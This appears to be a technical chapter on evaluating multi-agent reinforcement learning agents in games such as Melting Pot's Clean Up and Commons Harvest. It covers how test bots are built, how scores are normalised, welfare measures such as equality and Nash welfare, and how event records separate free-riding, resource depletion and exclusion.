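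In version 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues let players differ within the game itself by giving each one a role, which determines what it can observe and do. In Allelopathic Harvest, a player's role also determines whether it prefers red or green berries. Developers can now submit different agents for different roles, and the tester draws each focal player from the agents trained for its role. A "substrate factory" is a function that takes a list of roles and returns a game with those players. Developers have this function during training but do not know which list of roles the test will use. For example, they might train with eight players of each preference. The test might then place four of their red-preferring agents among twelve bots that plant green, in which case the four do best to accept a green field.

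Roles do not help the seven specialists in Clean Up, because the same rules apply to every player in that game. The new version also expanded the suite from 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios.

### Building the bots

The quality of a test with unfamiliar co-players is limited by the quality of those co-players. Melting Pot's designers train its bots with reinforcement learning so that they don't have to program every movement by hand. Leibo and colleagues describe three stages for creating them.

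In the first stage, specification, the designer decides how the bot should behave and looks for a reward that will produce that behaviour. The game software registers events such as eating an apple or hitting a player with the beam, and the designer can attach a reward to any of them, even one that earns nothing in the real game. For instance, a bot rewarded for cleaning becomes an altruist. To get bots that never use the beam in Commons Harvest: Open, the designers gave them a negative reward whenever they fired it.

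Some behaviour is too complex to train with a single reward. For example, a bot that cleans only while others clean has to watch its co-players and change its behaviour in response. For such cases the designers build what they call a puppet, which combines a network trained to pursue several simple goals with a short hand-written program that switches between the goals as events occur.

Commons Harvest: Partnership posed a harder problem because the designers wanted trustworthy partners but did not know how to train them. They drew an invisible line through the middle of each room and punished bots for crossing it. The bots learned to stay on their own sides, so each guarded its own entrance and harvested its own half with restraint. Although these bots have learned nothing about trust, they look like reliable partners to a focal player.

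In the second stage, the designers train the bots with a varied group of agents, including some likely to resemble future focal agents, because the bots must also work beside focal agents they have not encountered in training. A bot's training partners also affect its behavior. The designers obtained aggressive bots for Territory: Rooms by giving them the normal reward but training them alongside others that were rewarded for destruction.

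In the third stage, quality control, the designers run 10 to 30 episodes in which each candidate plays with other bots, familiar and unfamiliar. If a bot was trained to bring about a certain event but fails to do so, they reject it.

This check covers individual bots among other bots, so it can miss errors in how the scenarios are assembled. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot* lists two such errors from the 2023 contest. One Clean Up scenario used the wrong puppet, and one Territory: Rooms scenario duplicated another. The maintainers later corrected both. Even in a correctly assembled scenario, a bot may behave differently among focal agents than among other bots, so testers should watch some recorded episodes before interpreting a score.

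### A free-rider in three modes

Consider an agent that always eats and never cleans. In Clean Up its return depends on whether anyone else looks after the river.

In visitor mode, three copies of the agent join four altruistic bots, which rarely eat and spend most of their time cleaning the river. It stays clean, so apples keep growing, and the visitors eat them. The focal per-capita return averages only the three visitors' returns, so it is high.

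In resident mode, three bots join four copies of the agent, and they too do nothing but eat. Nobody cleans, so pollution passes the threshold, apples stop growing and the score falls to about zero. The same happens in universalization mode, where all seven players are copies of the agent.

The agents that Leibo and colleagues trained with OPRE on their own return came close to this pattern. The table gives their focal per-capita returns next to those of "exploiters", agents trained on the test scenario itself:

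| Company | Focal players | OPRE | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four altruists | 3 | 330.6 | 722.6 |
| Four turn-takers that clean first | 3 | 181.3 | 385.9 |
| Four turn-takers that eat first | 3 | 126.0 | 225.6 |
| Three free-riders | 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| None (universalization) | 7 | 0.0 | – |

The turn-takers alternate between cleaning and eating every 250 steps. The OPRE agents' return falls as the bots clean less, and it reaches zero when no bot cleans. A tester who ran only the visitor scenarios would have concluded that the agents were moderately successful.

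However, the OPRE agents were probably not pure free-riders. Six of them earned 76.8 each when they played with one bot that was meant to clean only while another player cleaned. If the agents had never cleaned and the bot had behaved as intended, nobody would have cleaned and no apples would have grown. Either the agents cleaned occasionally or the bot sometimes started without them, and the returns do not show which.

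A high score among the altruists also doesn't prove bad conduct, because when four players are already cleaning, the group gains most if the visitors eat. An agent that cleans only when too few others do would eat here too. But it would clean among the free-riders and among its own copies, and earn something where a pure free-rider earns nothing. The other modes therefore add to the visitor score and help explain it.

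In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, by contrast, a high visitor score can come with a lower total return for the group. In one scenario, a single focal agent visits seven bots that nearly always cooperate, and Leibo and colleagues write that a rational visitor should exploit them. With version 2.0's payoffs, each full defection against a cooperator lowers the pair's total from 6 to 5 and raises the defector's share from 3 to 5, but the focal per-capita return includes only the defector's gain.

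A low universalization score does not identify the agent's fault. Seven players who always clean and never eat earn nothing, so an agent that is far too generous gets the same result as a free-rider. To distinguish the two, the tester has to look at what the players did or compare the result with the visitor scores, because a free-rider scores well among altruists while an agent that only cleans still earns nothing.

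### Putting scores on a common scale

Raw returns are hard to compare across scenarios. A return of 28.4 would be dismal among Clean Up's altruists, but it was the best that any trained agent achieved among the free-riders. Leibo and colleagues therefore convert each focal per-capita return x into a score between 0 and 1, using the worst and best agents in the same scenario:

score = (x − worst) ÷ (best − worst).

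This is min-max normalisation. Two special agents are meant to provide the end points. A random agent, which picks its actions blindly, should be the worst. An exploiter should be the best, since it has practised on the test for up to a billion steps. As an example, take the Clean Up scenario in which five focal players meet two bots that clean only while at least two others clean:

| Agent | Focal per-capita return | Score |
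|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.0 | 0 |
| OPRE, trained on its own return | 134.4 | 0.40 |
| Exploiter | 256.1 | 0.93 |
| V-MPO, trained on the group's mean return | 271.7 | 1 |

V-MPO, another learning algorithm, beat the exploiter here without ever having met these bots. This happened because each exploiter learns from its own return, even when several of them fill the focal places. They may have learned the bots' habits perfectly and still face a social dilemma among themselves, since each does better if another exploiter goes to the river. The dilemma doesn't arise among four altruists, where the exploiters need not clean, but among three free-riders someone has to clean, and the exploiters earned 0.0.

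Commons Harvest: Open has the same problem. When two aggressive bots joined a group of fourteen exploiters, the exploiters earned 16.1 each, while V-MPO agents trained on the group's mean return earned 24.5. An exploiter can learn to hit the bots with its beam by practicing on the scenario, but it still has a reason to take the last apple before another exploiter does. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters who share rewards within their group might provide a better upper bound. Such a group would aim directly at a high focal per-capita return, but sharing rewards would give it no more reason to spare the bots.

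The lower end of the scale can fail too, because random agents don't always do worst. In the universalization test of Commons Harvest: Open, random agents earned 30.3 each, nearly twice the 16.1 to 16.3 earned by agents trained on their own return. The random agents ate too slowly to strip the orchard. A trained agent therefore scored 0, and the random agent scored about 0.29.

Agapiou and colleagues report similar problems in version 2.0. In 16 scenarios, including the one with free-riding visitors in Clean Up, exploiters did no better than random agents at first. This sets the top of the scale too low, so ordinary agents look better than they are. In Coins the bottom is too low, because the random agent's return is very negative. If it gets −90, habitual defectors get 0 and the best agent gets 10, the defectors score 0.9. When the researchers watched the agents, they found that none had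 learned to cooperate in Coins, despite their impressive scores.

Normalisation also changes how much each scenario counts in an average, which can be an advantage. In the Clean Up scenarios with altruists and with free-riders, OPRE agents trained on their own return earned 330.6 and 0.0 respectively, a mean of 165.3. Those trained on the group's return earned 290.7 and 18.7, a mean of 154.7. The agents trained on their own return have the higher raw mean because the scenario with altruists has far more apples and dominates the average. After normalisation, they lead by about 0.06 among the altruists but trail by 0.66 among the free-riders, so the ranking reverses. Raw returns should therefore be published alongside any normalised average.

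Another drawback is that a new best or worst agent changes every other agent's score. The 2023 contest avoided this by taking both end points from the published results of version 2.0, according to AIcrowd, the website that hosted the contest. Entrants could therefore score below 0 or above 1.

### Why the primary score covers only the focal players

The designers wanted one clear number for comparing learning algorithms across the whole suite. Agapiou and colleagues explain that other reasonable measures, such as the collective return, do not work everywhere. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always another's loss, the collective return is zero however well the focal agents play. The focal per-capita return still differs between good and bad play if some of the opponents come from the background population.

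This is a good reason for a suite that includes purely competitive games, but a weak one for someone who tests only mixed-motive games, where the collective return varies with how the players behave. In Clean Up or Commons Harvest, a tester can report both individual and collective return.

The designers recommend further measures for judging whether agents are fit for practical use. They propose the background per-capita return, the mean return of the bots, as an indication of how the agents might affect people. If it falls when the focal agents arrive, the agents may be causing harm that their own score does not reflect. They also propose measuring how unequal the bots' returns are, to see whether any benefit or harm falls on a few of them. The tester can calculate both measures from episodes already run.

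A low background return alone is not evidence of harm. Clean Up's altruists, for example, rarely eat, so their return is low whichever focal agents join them. To detect harm, the tester can put different focal agents into the same scenario and compare the bots' returns. Leibo and colleagues did this in 2021, but left out resident scenarios because these contain too few bots for a reliable figure. Harm to a small minority is therefore the hardest kind to detect with these measures.

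The primary score also does not measure inequality among the focal players. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge this for Commons Harvest: Closed. If agents took turns in the rooms instead of shutting others out, and the total harvest stayed the same, their score would not improve.

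## Computing welfare from the players' returns

A tester can combine the players' returns in several ways, and the choice can affect which group looks better. For example, two groups of four players might play the same game. In group A, three players earn 40 each and the fourth earns nothing. In group B, all four earn 28.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Better group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective return | 120 | 112 | A |
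| Equality | 0.75 | 1 | B |
| Lowest return | 0 | 28 | B |
| Nash welfare | 0 | 28 | B |

The returns alone don't show why A's fourth player earned nothing. It may have cleaned a river for the others, or the others may have kept it away from the apples. In the formulas below, N is the number of players, T is the number of steps in an episode, and Rᵢ is the return of player i.

### Collective return

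Perolat, Leibo and colleagues introduced four measures for groups with mixed motives in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017): efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. Efficiency is another name for the collective return,

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N.

It measures how much the group produced but not who received it. A group in which one player earns 120 and the rest earn nothing gets the same result as group A.

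Papers scale this number differently. The 2017 paper describes efficiency as an average over players, but its formula divides the total by T, the number of steps in the episode. Group A's efficiency could therefore be 120 as a total, 30 per player or, in an episode of 1,000 steps, 0.12 per step. The choice doesn't affect comparisons between groups of the same size that play for the same time, but it can affect comparisons between papers. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) divides by T and reports an efficiency of 2.75 for ten players over 1,000 steps, which is a collective return of 2,750, or 275 per player.

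### Equality and its denominator

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality:

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) ÷ (2N × Σᵢ Rᵢ).

The double sum counts the difference between each pair of players twice. In group A, the fourth player differs by 40 from each of the other three, so the sum is 6 × 40 = 240. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 120 = 960, so the Gini coefficient is 0.25 and equality is 0.75. In group B, all differences are zero, so equality is 1.

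Equality shows whether a few players took most of the reward, but not how large the total reward was. Four players who earn 1 each get the same perfect score as group B. If nobody earns anything, the formula divides zero by zero, and the tester has to decide what to report. Reporting 1 would make a group that earned nothing look ideal.

A value of 0.75 also seems high for a group in which one player got nothing. This is because the factor 2N keeps equality at 1/N even when one player earns everything, which is 0.25 in a group of four and 0.06 in a group of sixteen. Replacing 2N with 2(N − 1) makes equality 0 whenever one player earns everything. Group A's equality then falls to 1 − 240 ÷ 720, or 0.67, with the same returns. Multiplying a published value's distance from 1 by N ÷ (N − 1) gives its distance from 1 on the new scale.

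### Returns of the background players

If groups A and B consisted of bots, the background per-capita return from the previous section would be 30 for A and 28 for B. Like the collective return, it can look good while one bot gets nothing. Leibo and colleagues therefore pair it with background positive-income equality:

Q = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ⁺ − rⱼ⁺|) ÷ (2m × Σᵢ rᵢ⁺),

where m is the number of bots and rᵢ⁺ is bot i's return, or zero if that return is negative.

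The paper states that Q is 0 when only one bot has a positive return, but its printed formula, which has 2m in the denominator, gives 1/m, which is 0.25 with four bots and 0.5 with two. Replacing 2m with 2(m − 1) would make the statement correct. Comparisons between scenarios with different numbers of bots should use that version, because the printed formula rates the same total monopoly as twice as equal among two bots as among four.

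The two background measures can move in opposite directions. In Chicken in the Matrix, agents trained on the group's mean return greatly raised the bots' mean return but made their returns slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues suspect this happened because only some bots found a cooperative agent to exploit.

### Sustainability and peace

Sustainability is the average time at which players collect reward:

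S = (1 ÷ N) × Σᵢ tᵢ,

where tᵢ is the mean step at which player i receives a positive reward. Suppose the three earners in group A strip the orchard at an even pace in the first 200 steps of a 1,000-step episode, while group B eats steadily to the end. A's earners then have a mean time of about 100 and B's players about 500. A's fourth player never collects anything, so its tᵢ has no value. Leaving it out gives A a sustainability of 100, and entering zero gives 75. The formula does not settle which is right, so a tester has to state the choice.

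A low sustainability value suggests that a resource ran out early. A high value is harder to interpret, because sustainability depends on when players collect reward, not how much they collect. If the only apple eaten were eaten at the last step, sustainability would be nearly 1,000. In Gallego's version of Gathering, the apple game with a beam, a simple reinforcement learner had a sustainability of 508 and the best program written by a language model had 503, even though the learner collected only a sixth as many apples.

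Peace is the average number of players who are in the game rather than in a time-out after a hit:

P = N − (total steps that players spend in time-out) ÷ T.

If A's fourth player spends 800 of the 1,000 steps in time-out, peace is 3.2 for A, compared with the maximum of 4 for B. Missed shots don't affect peace, nor do threats that keep a player away without a shot. The value also depends on how long a hit removes a player, which is 25 steps in the 2017 game and 50 in Melting Pot's Clean Up, so the same number of hits lowers peace twice as much in Clean Up.

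The four measures are most informative together. Perolat and colleagues tracked them while agents learned to harvest a shared orchard by trial and error. At first the agents moved almost at random, and efficiency was already near its peak. Then they learned to find apples quickly. After about 900 training episodes they began to strip the orchard, and at the lowest point they collected less than half as much as at the start. Finally they learned to hit one another with the beam. Peace declined, but efficiency and sustainability recovered and slightly exceeded their original levels, because fewer agents were harvesting at any moment. A tester who saw only the collective return would have found little difference between the untrained agents and the trained ones that fought.

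Gallego uses the combination as feedback for language models, which write a program for all ten players and improve it over three rounds. In a version of Clean Up where each cleaning action takes 1 from the cleaner's reward, a group can earn the same total with too few cleaners or too many. Sustainability is low when there are too few, because apples run out, and equality is low when there are too many, because the cleaners lose reward while the others eat. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received the four measures as well as the mean reward, its programs reached an average efficiency of 2.75, compared with 1.79 for the reward alone. Individual results overlapped considerably, ranging from 1.44 to 3.49 with the measures and from 1.16 to 2.57 without them, and Gathering showed almost no difference.

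### Lowest return and Nash welfare

The lowest return, the smallest Rᵢ, is also called Rawlsian welfare, after the philosopher John Rawls. It is the quickest way to check whether any player fared badly, but it ignores the other players' returns. A group earning 28, 100, 100 and 100 scores no higher on this measure than group B.

Nash welfare lies between the lowest return and the collective return. In its plain form it is the geometric mean of the returns,

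(R₁ × R₂ × … × R_N)^(1/N).

For a fixed total, Nash welfare is largest when all returns are equal, and it rises when everyone earns more. Group B has a Nash welfare of 28, while Group A has 0 because one of the returns multiplied together is zero. The measure's main weakness is that a group in which all four players earn nothing also scores 0.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, avoid the problem with a modified formula:

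NW = exp[(1 ÷ N) × Σᵢ log(1 + max(0, Rᵢ + c))] − 1.

The added 1 prevents a single zero from wiping out the result. The shift c raises all returns by the same amount, so that small losses still count. Both changes affect the comparison between A and B:

| Shift c | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2 | 28 |
| 5 | 26.6 | 33 |
| 20 | 45.7 | 48 |
| 100 | 128.7 | 128 |

A large shift makes the differences between players small relative to their returns, so the geometric mean approaches the ordinary mean, which favours A. The ranking reverses at a shift of about 59. A tester should therefore fix c before seeing the results, keep it as small as the game allows and publish it.

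*GT-HarmBench* uses a different reference point, each player's lowest possible payoff in the game. It subtracts this from the player's payoff and multiplies the differences across players, so adding a constant to all of one player's payoffs doesn't change the result. The lowest payoff is easy to find in a payoff table, but a spatial game like Clean Up has no such table, so the tester would have to choose a reference point, such as each player's return when nobody cooperates.

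### Negative returns

Some games charge players for cleaning or for firing a beam, and a hit can cost the target 50. Equality then becomes unreliable, because its denominator contains the total return. The following groups differ only in the fourth player:

| Returns | Collective return | Equality (with 2N) | Positive-income equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40, 0 | 120 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 40, 40, 40, −100 | 20 | −4.25 | 0.75 |
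| 40, 40, 40, −130 | −10 | 13.75 | 0.75 |

As the total approaches zero, equality falls without limit. When the total is negative, the sign flips and the most unequal group scores well above 1, the value for perfect equality. In Gallego's results for Clean Up, equality fell as low as −15.9 but never exceeded 1.00, even though some programs had a negative total, for which the printed formula should give a value above 1 whenever returns differ. The software probably handled negative totals separately, and a tester should check what their own software does.

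Setting negative returns to zero, as Melting Pot's background measure does, keeps the result between 0 and 1. But it discards the size of the loss, so all three groups in the table get 0.75. Nash welfare has the same problem when c is too small. In a version of Commons Harvest where a hit subtracts 50 from the target's return, one training method that Mohamed and colleagues tested produced an average collective return of −1,935 and a lowest return of −771. With c = 0, the formula treats a return of −771 the same as a return of zero. For such games, the lowest return and the difference between the highest and lowest returns are safer, because neither divides by the total or discards losses.

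### Choosing the averaging period

Everything so far assumes that Rᵢ comes from one episode. Suppose group A plays many episodes, and the players take equal turns ending up with nothing. Equality is still 0.75 in every episode, but over time each player averages 30. Those averages give an equality of 1, and the lowest return and the plain Nash welfare are both 30. Group A now ties with B on equality and beats it on everything else in the opening table. Whether A is exploitative or well organised therefore depends on whether the same player always gets nothing.

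The same problem arises within an episode. Two players who take turns eating apples receive unequal rewards at every step, though their returns may be equal by the end. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) trains agents to prefer fair outcomes. It compares their returns rather than single rewards because players receive rewards at different times.

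The problem is unavoidable in Escape Room, a game that Mohamed and colleagues use. Five agents have up to five steps to get out of a room. At each step, an agent can stay where it is, pull a lever or go to the door. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1. If at least three agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and every agent at the door receives 10. The highest possible total is 17, with two agents at 10 and three at −1. The lowest return in such an episode is −1 regardless of which agents pull the lever.

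To distinguish shared from fixed roles, the researchers average each agent's return over the final part of training and only then compute the measures:

| Group | Collective return | Lowest return | Nash welfare (c = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pulls | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| The same three always pull | 17 | −1 | 6.96 |
| Trained agents share the lever | 13.08 | 1.27 | 7.50 |
| Perfect turn-taking (calculated) | 17 | 3.4 | 8.4 |

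The agents in the third row learned with a ledger, a running record of what each agent had earned in past episodes. An agent that had been ahead got less credit for further gains. This spread the burden of pulling the lever but reduced the total return by about a quarter, because the agents did not coordinate. Exactly three of them pulled at the first step in only 18% of cases, as often as if each had decided independently.

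No single column would be enough to judge these groups. The group that always escapes at the expense of the same three agents ranks below the group that does nothing on lowest return, but above the group that shares the lever on collective return. Nash welfare puts the groups in a more sensible order, but its values are easy to misread because the formula doesn't remove the shift afterwards, so a group that does nothing scores 5. The rise from 6.96 to 7.50 looks like an 8% improvement, but it is 28% after subtracting 5 from both numbers.

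Mohamed and colleagues also check the roles directly by recording how often each agent leaves the room and computing the standard deviation of the five rates. The standard deviation is about 0.5 if the same two agents always leave and 0 if all leave equally often. They count the lever as shared if the standard deviation is below 0.20 and every agent has a positive average return. All eight training runs with the ledger met this test, with an average standard deviation of 0.13. This result confirms that the burden moved between agents, but not that they took turns in a fixed order.

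When averaging returns over many episodes, the tester should average by agent. In Escape Room each agent keeps the same number in every episode of a run, so averaging by number does this. If software assigns agents to places at random in each episode, averaging by place makes returns look equal even when one agent always cleans, because every place has held the cleaner equally often. Similarly, agent 1 may be the cleaner in one training run and agent 4 in the next, so the tester should compute each measure within a run before averaging across runs.

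An average can also cover too long a period. Perolat and colleagues looked for lasting inequality by tracking the later reward of the agent that earned most in the first 1,000 training episodes. On a map with four walled regions, each with a single entrance, the early leader eventually lost its advantage. When one region had denser apples, the other agents never caught up. An average over all of training would blur the difference between a temporary and a lasting advantage, and hide a long period in which other agents earned little. If players cannot make up for a bad episode later, the tester should also report the measures for single episodes.

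Returns from a single episode exaggerate inequality because they depend partly on luck. Even four identical players will rarely finish with the same return, and the lowest return will always belong to the unluckiest of them. Averaging returns over more episodes reduces this effect.

### Choosing a welfare function

The collective return, Nash welfare and the lowest return differ in how much weight they give to the players who earn least. A formula that economists use, and that Wei and colleagues adapted for training agents, puts all three on one scale. With equal weights for all players it is

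W = ((R₁^ρ + … + R_N^ρ) ÷ N)^(1/ρ).

At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary mean, so it ranks groups of the same size by collective return. As ρ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the plain Nash welfare, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it becomes the lowest return. (Wei and colleagues describe ρ = 0 as no concern for inequality, but in their formula that is the case at ρ = 1.)

Group B scores 28 at every value of ρ because its players earn equal returns. Group A scores 30 at ρ = 1, 29.1 at 0.9, 27.9 at 0.8 and 22.5 at 0.5. A tester would prefer A only if they set ρ above about 0.81, which gives very little weight to how the group divides its reward.

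The formula fails for negative returns, so Wei and colleagues apply it to gains and losses separately and subtract the result for losses. This works for training in their games, but in a welfare score, the same setting that favours equal gains also favours putting the whole loss on one player. At ρ = 0.5, four losses of 25 reduce the score by 25, while a single loss of 100 reduces it by only 6.25.

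*GT-HarmBench* compares three welfare functions across 1,535 scenarios, each a two-player game with two choices per player. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the payoffs, Rawlsian welfare is the lower payoff, and Nash welfare is the product described earlier. All three give the same best outcome in 90% of scenarios. The rest are all games of Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst result for both players.

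The condition 2R > T + S from the first section explains this, since it means that two cooperators have a higher total than a cooperator and a defector. It holds in all of the benchmark's Prisoner's Dilemmas but only 61% of its Chicken scenarios. The totals are tied in another 33%, and the unequal outcome has the higher total in the remaining 6%. Rawlsian welfare still favours mutual cooperation in both of these cases, and Nash welfare does so when the totals are tied.

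In Melting Pot's version of Chicken, whose lowest payoff is 0, the unequal outcome also has the higher total:

| Outcome | Sum | Lower return | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (3 and 3) | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| One exploits the other (5 and 2) | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| They take turns exploiting (3.5 each on average) | 7 | 3.5 | 12.25 |

Here the same outcome is best by both the sum of returns and Nash welfare, and mutual cooperation is best only by the lowest return. Over many encounters, taking turns is best on all three measures, so they agree when returns are averaged over a longer period.

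The result in Chicken also depends heavily on the exact payoffs, which the language model GPT-5.1 generated for the benchmark. The researchers redrew the payoffs 1,000 times, keeping their ranking and, in the Prisoner's Dilemmas, the condition 2R > T + S. The outcome with the highest sum changed in 67% of the draws for Chicken and never in the other games. Adding payoffs also assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same to both players, which may not be true.

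The 90% agreement should not reassure someone who tests larger groups in spatial games. With two players in mirror-image positions, few outcomes combine a high total with a very unequal division. With five players, a group can leave one of them with nothing at little cost to the total. Mohamed and colleagues tried 108 training settings for five agents in Clean Up and selected the best setting for each learning method, once by collective return and once by Nash welfare. The two criteria chose the same setting for 16 of 21 methods. But the best setting overall was different:

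| Selected by | Collective return | Lowest return | Nash welfare (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective return | 1,405 | 5.3 | 64.6 |
| Nash welfare | 1,353 | 251.5 | 269.9 |

These are averages over eight new training runs. The difference in collective return is well within the variation between runs, but the poorest agent earned almost fifty times as much under the setting chosen using Nash welfare. A developer who looked only at collective return would have chosen the other setting, even though its higher total may be due to chance.

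Nash welfare can also be misleading. In Commons Harvest, several settings scored best on it because all agents earned equally little, about as much as agents trained without any concern for others. The highest Nash welfare in that game, 42.0, went to agents whose training ignored the other agents' returns and only rescaled their own reward. A good welfare score is therefore not evidence that an agent takes others into account.

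### Which measures to report together

Evaluators should report the collective return and the lowest return for every mixed-motive test, along with either Nash welfare and its shift or, if no return is negative, equality and its denominator. They should compute these measures from each agent's average return over many episodes and state the period. They should add sustainability if a resource can run out, peace if players can remove one another, and both background measures if the test includes bots. Publishing each agent's return as well lets readers apply other welfare functions.

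## Telling free-riding, depletion and exclusion apart

Welfare measures show how a group fared but not why. In the previous section's group A, three players earned 40 each and the fourth earned nothing. To find the cause, a tester needs an event record, which lists what each player did, where and at which step. Suppose three Clean Up games with four players all end with these returns:

| Record | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
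|---|---|---|---|
| Waste cleared by the fourth player | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Waste cleared by the other three | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Fourth player's steps in time-out | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Fourth player's steps in the orchard | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Collective return, equality, lowest return and Nash welfare are the same in all three games. In game 1, three players free-ride on the fourth player's work. In game 2, the fourth player is hit 16 times, and each hit removes it for 50 steps. In game 3, nobody harms the fourth player, but it never goes near the apples, probably because it has not learned to find them.

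Low returns across the whole group are just as ambiguous. A dirty river, a bare orchard and constant fighting can all produce them.

### Counting contributions

A contribution count is the number of times a player did the work that a public good depends on, such as clearing a piece of waste. Dividing it by the team's total gives the player's share of the work, sᵢ. Guo and colleagues combine the shares into an effective number of cleaners:

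effective number = 1 ÷ (s₁² + … + s_N²).

If everyone who cleans does the same amount, this equals the number of cleaners. The more lopsided the work, the closer it gets to 1. The following teams of five each clear 100 pieces of waste:

| Pieces cleared by each player | Players who cleaned at all | Sum of squared shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 5 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
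| 80, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A headcount gives the first and third teams the same result, although one player does four fifths of the third team's work. The effective number distinguishes these teams, but it does not depend on how much a team cleans. Five players who clear one piece each also get a 5, even if the river is filthy.

A tester should therefore report total cleaning alongside the effective number. If the effective number falls while total cleaning and returns hold steady, Guo and colleagues conclude that the players have specialised. If total cleaning and returns fall too, they conclude that some players have begun to free-ride.

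That rule is too lenient, because a team can keep its river clean while the cleaners get nothing for it. Mohamed and colleagues compare each agent's share of the cleaning with its share of the apples. In their five-player Clean Up, an equal split would give the two poorest agents 40% of the cleaning. Among the learners they examined this way, the group with the highest collective return earned 1,530, but its two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. The poorest agent earned nothing, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. Total cleaning alone would not reveal this imbalance. Another training method produced a collective return of 1,353, with the two poorest agents doing 51% of the cleaning and every agent getting about a fifth of the apples.

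The agents in that first group also received a reward when others did well, so the cleaners were not making a mistake by their own objective. The apples still went to the agents that left the cleaning to them. The roles did not even out later, since the poorest agent's return levelled off within the first two million of five million training steps and did not rise after that.

The effective number also depends on the period measured. If a different player does all the cleaning in each of five episodes, the effective number is 1 in each episode but 5 over the whole series. A low value in one episode can even be ideal, as in Melting Pot's Clean Up, where apples grow fastest with two players at the river.

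The tester also has to decide what counts as a contribution. In OpenCleanup, Guo and colleagues' version of the game, players must turn dark waste into medium waste and then into light waste before they can clear it. The researchers count only cleared pieces. In one published example, an agent saw one co-player lighten 4 dark pieces, another lighten 11 medium pieces and a third clear 12 light ones. The effective number is 1 if only cleared pieces count, because the third player did all the clearing, and 2.6 if lightened pieces count too.

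A player's effort can also differ from its effect. Wei and colleagues use a version of Clean Up in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. In about a quarter of cases, a player that tries 20 times will succeed fewer than 8 or more than 12 times. Over a short episode, an unlucky cleaner can therefore look lazy unless the record includes failed attempts.

### Dating the collapse of a resource

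Depletion shows in the timing of the harvest and in the remaining stock. Guo and colleagues measure an orchard's lifetime, the step at which a player eats the last apple. Sustainability, the average time at which players collect reward, is a less direct measure because players who eat most of the apples early and then live on slow regrowth score low on it even though the orchard survives.

Lifetime can miss severe depletion, because an orchard with a single apple left still counts as alive even though it yields almost nothing. The tester should therefore plot the number of apples on the map at every step, preferably for each patch separately. A steady decline towards zero in the middle of an episode is much stronger evidence of depletion than a low return.

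The record should also include who took the last apples from each patch. If one player took them in most patches, the others may have been harvesting with restraint. If many different players did, the group was probably racing for what was left, and a player that held back had little chance of saving a patch.

A player that clears a patch in the last few steps of an episode barely reduces the group's total reward, because under Melting Pot's rules an eaten apple takes 40 steps on average to regrow even with plenty of apples nearby. The tester should therefore leave those harvests out when measuring depletion.

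### Recording attacks and access

To detect exclusion, a tester needs to know who fired at whom, whether each shot hit, how long each player was timed out and how much time each spent near the resource. The Peace metric gives only the average number of active players. If it is eight in a twelve-player game, an average of four players are timed out at each step. They may be the same four throughout, or each player may be out for a third of the episode. Counting each player's time-out steps distinguishes the two cases.

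Returns can suggest that agents attacked each other when hits are penalized. In Mohamed and colleagues' Commons Harvest, firing reduces an agent's reward by 1, and a hit reduces the target's by 50. The researchers attribute one group's average total of −1,935 to agents firing at one another. If no agent ate anything, either about 38 hits or 1,935 missed shots per episode would produce that total, so telling the two cases apart requires a record of attacks.

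Exclusion can also happen without anyone firing the beam, if a player has learned to avoid a dangerous rival. It then shows up in the players' positions, with one staying close to the apples and the others keeping away. But a player may also be absent because it is cleaning the river or cannot find its way to the apples. The tester can check by disabling the beam or removing the suspected excluder. If the absent player still doesn't return, exclusion is probably not the reason. This check works best with agents that can adapt during an episode or after some retraining, since a fixed policy may keep avoiding a danger that no longer exists.

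### Aggression in Gathering

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues used event counts in the first study of sequential social dilemmas. They trained pairs of agents in Gathering, the apple game in which two hits from a beam temporarily remove a rival. Each agent learned independently with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps.

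The researchers varied how long an eaten apple took to return and how long a hit player stayed out. They measured aggression as the number of times an agent used the beam, divided by the time both agents were in the game. This denominator matters because an agent has nobody to fire at while its rival is out. Suppose an agent fires 40 times in a 1,000-step episode in which both players are present for only 200 steps. Its rate is 0.2 shots per step. Dividing by all 1,000 steps would give 0.04, so agents that kept their rivals out for longer would appear less aggressive.

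Scarce apples and long removals made the agents more aggressive. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When later learning changed how often the agents fired, they almost always fired more.

Agents that gave more weight to future reward also attacked more, probably because an attack benefits the attacker only later, when it has the apples to itself. But in a game where apples returned faster than one agent could collect them, even these agents did not learn to attack, since removing the rival would have gained them nothing.

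Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience attacked less. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra practice helps more with dodging than with aiming.

Mutual aggression in Gathering need not lead to unequal returns. Two aggressive agents typically took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples. An agent that never fired at an aggressive rival got no time alone. A tester who measured only equality could therefore miss the fighting when both agents were aggressive.

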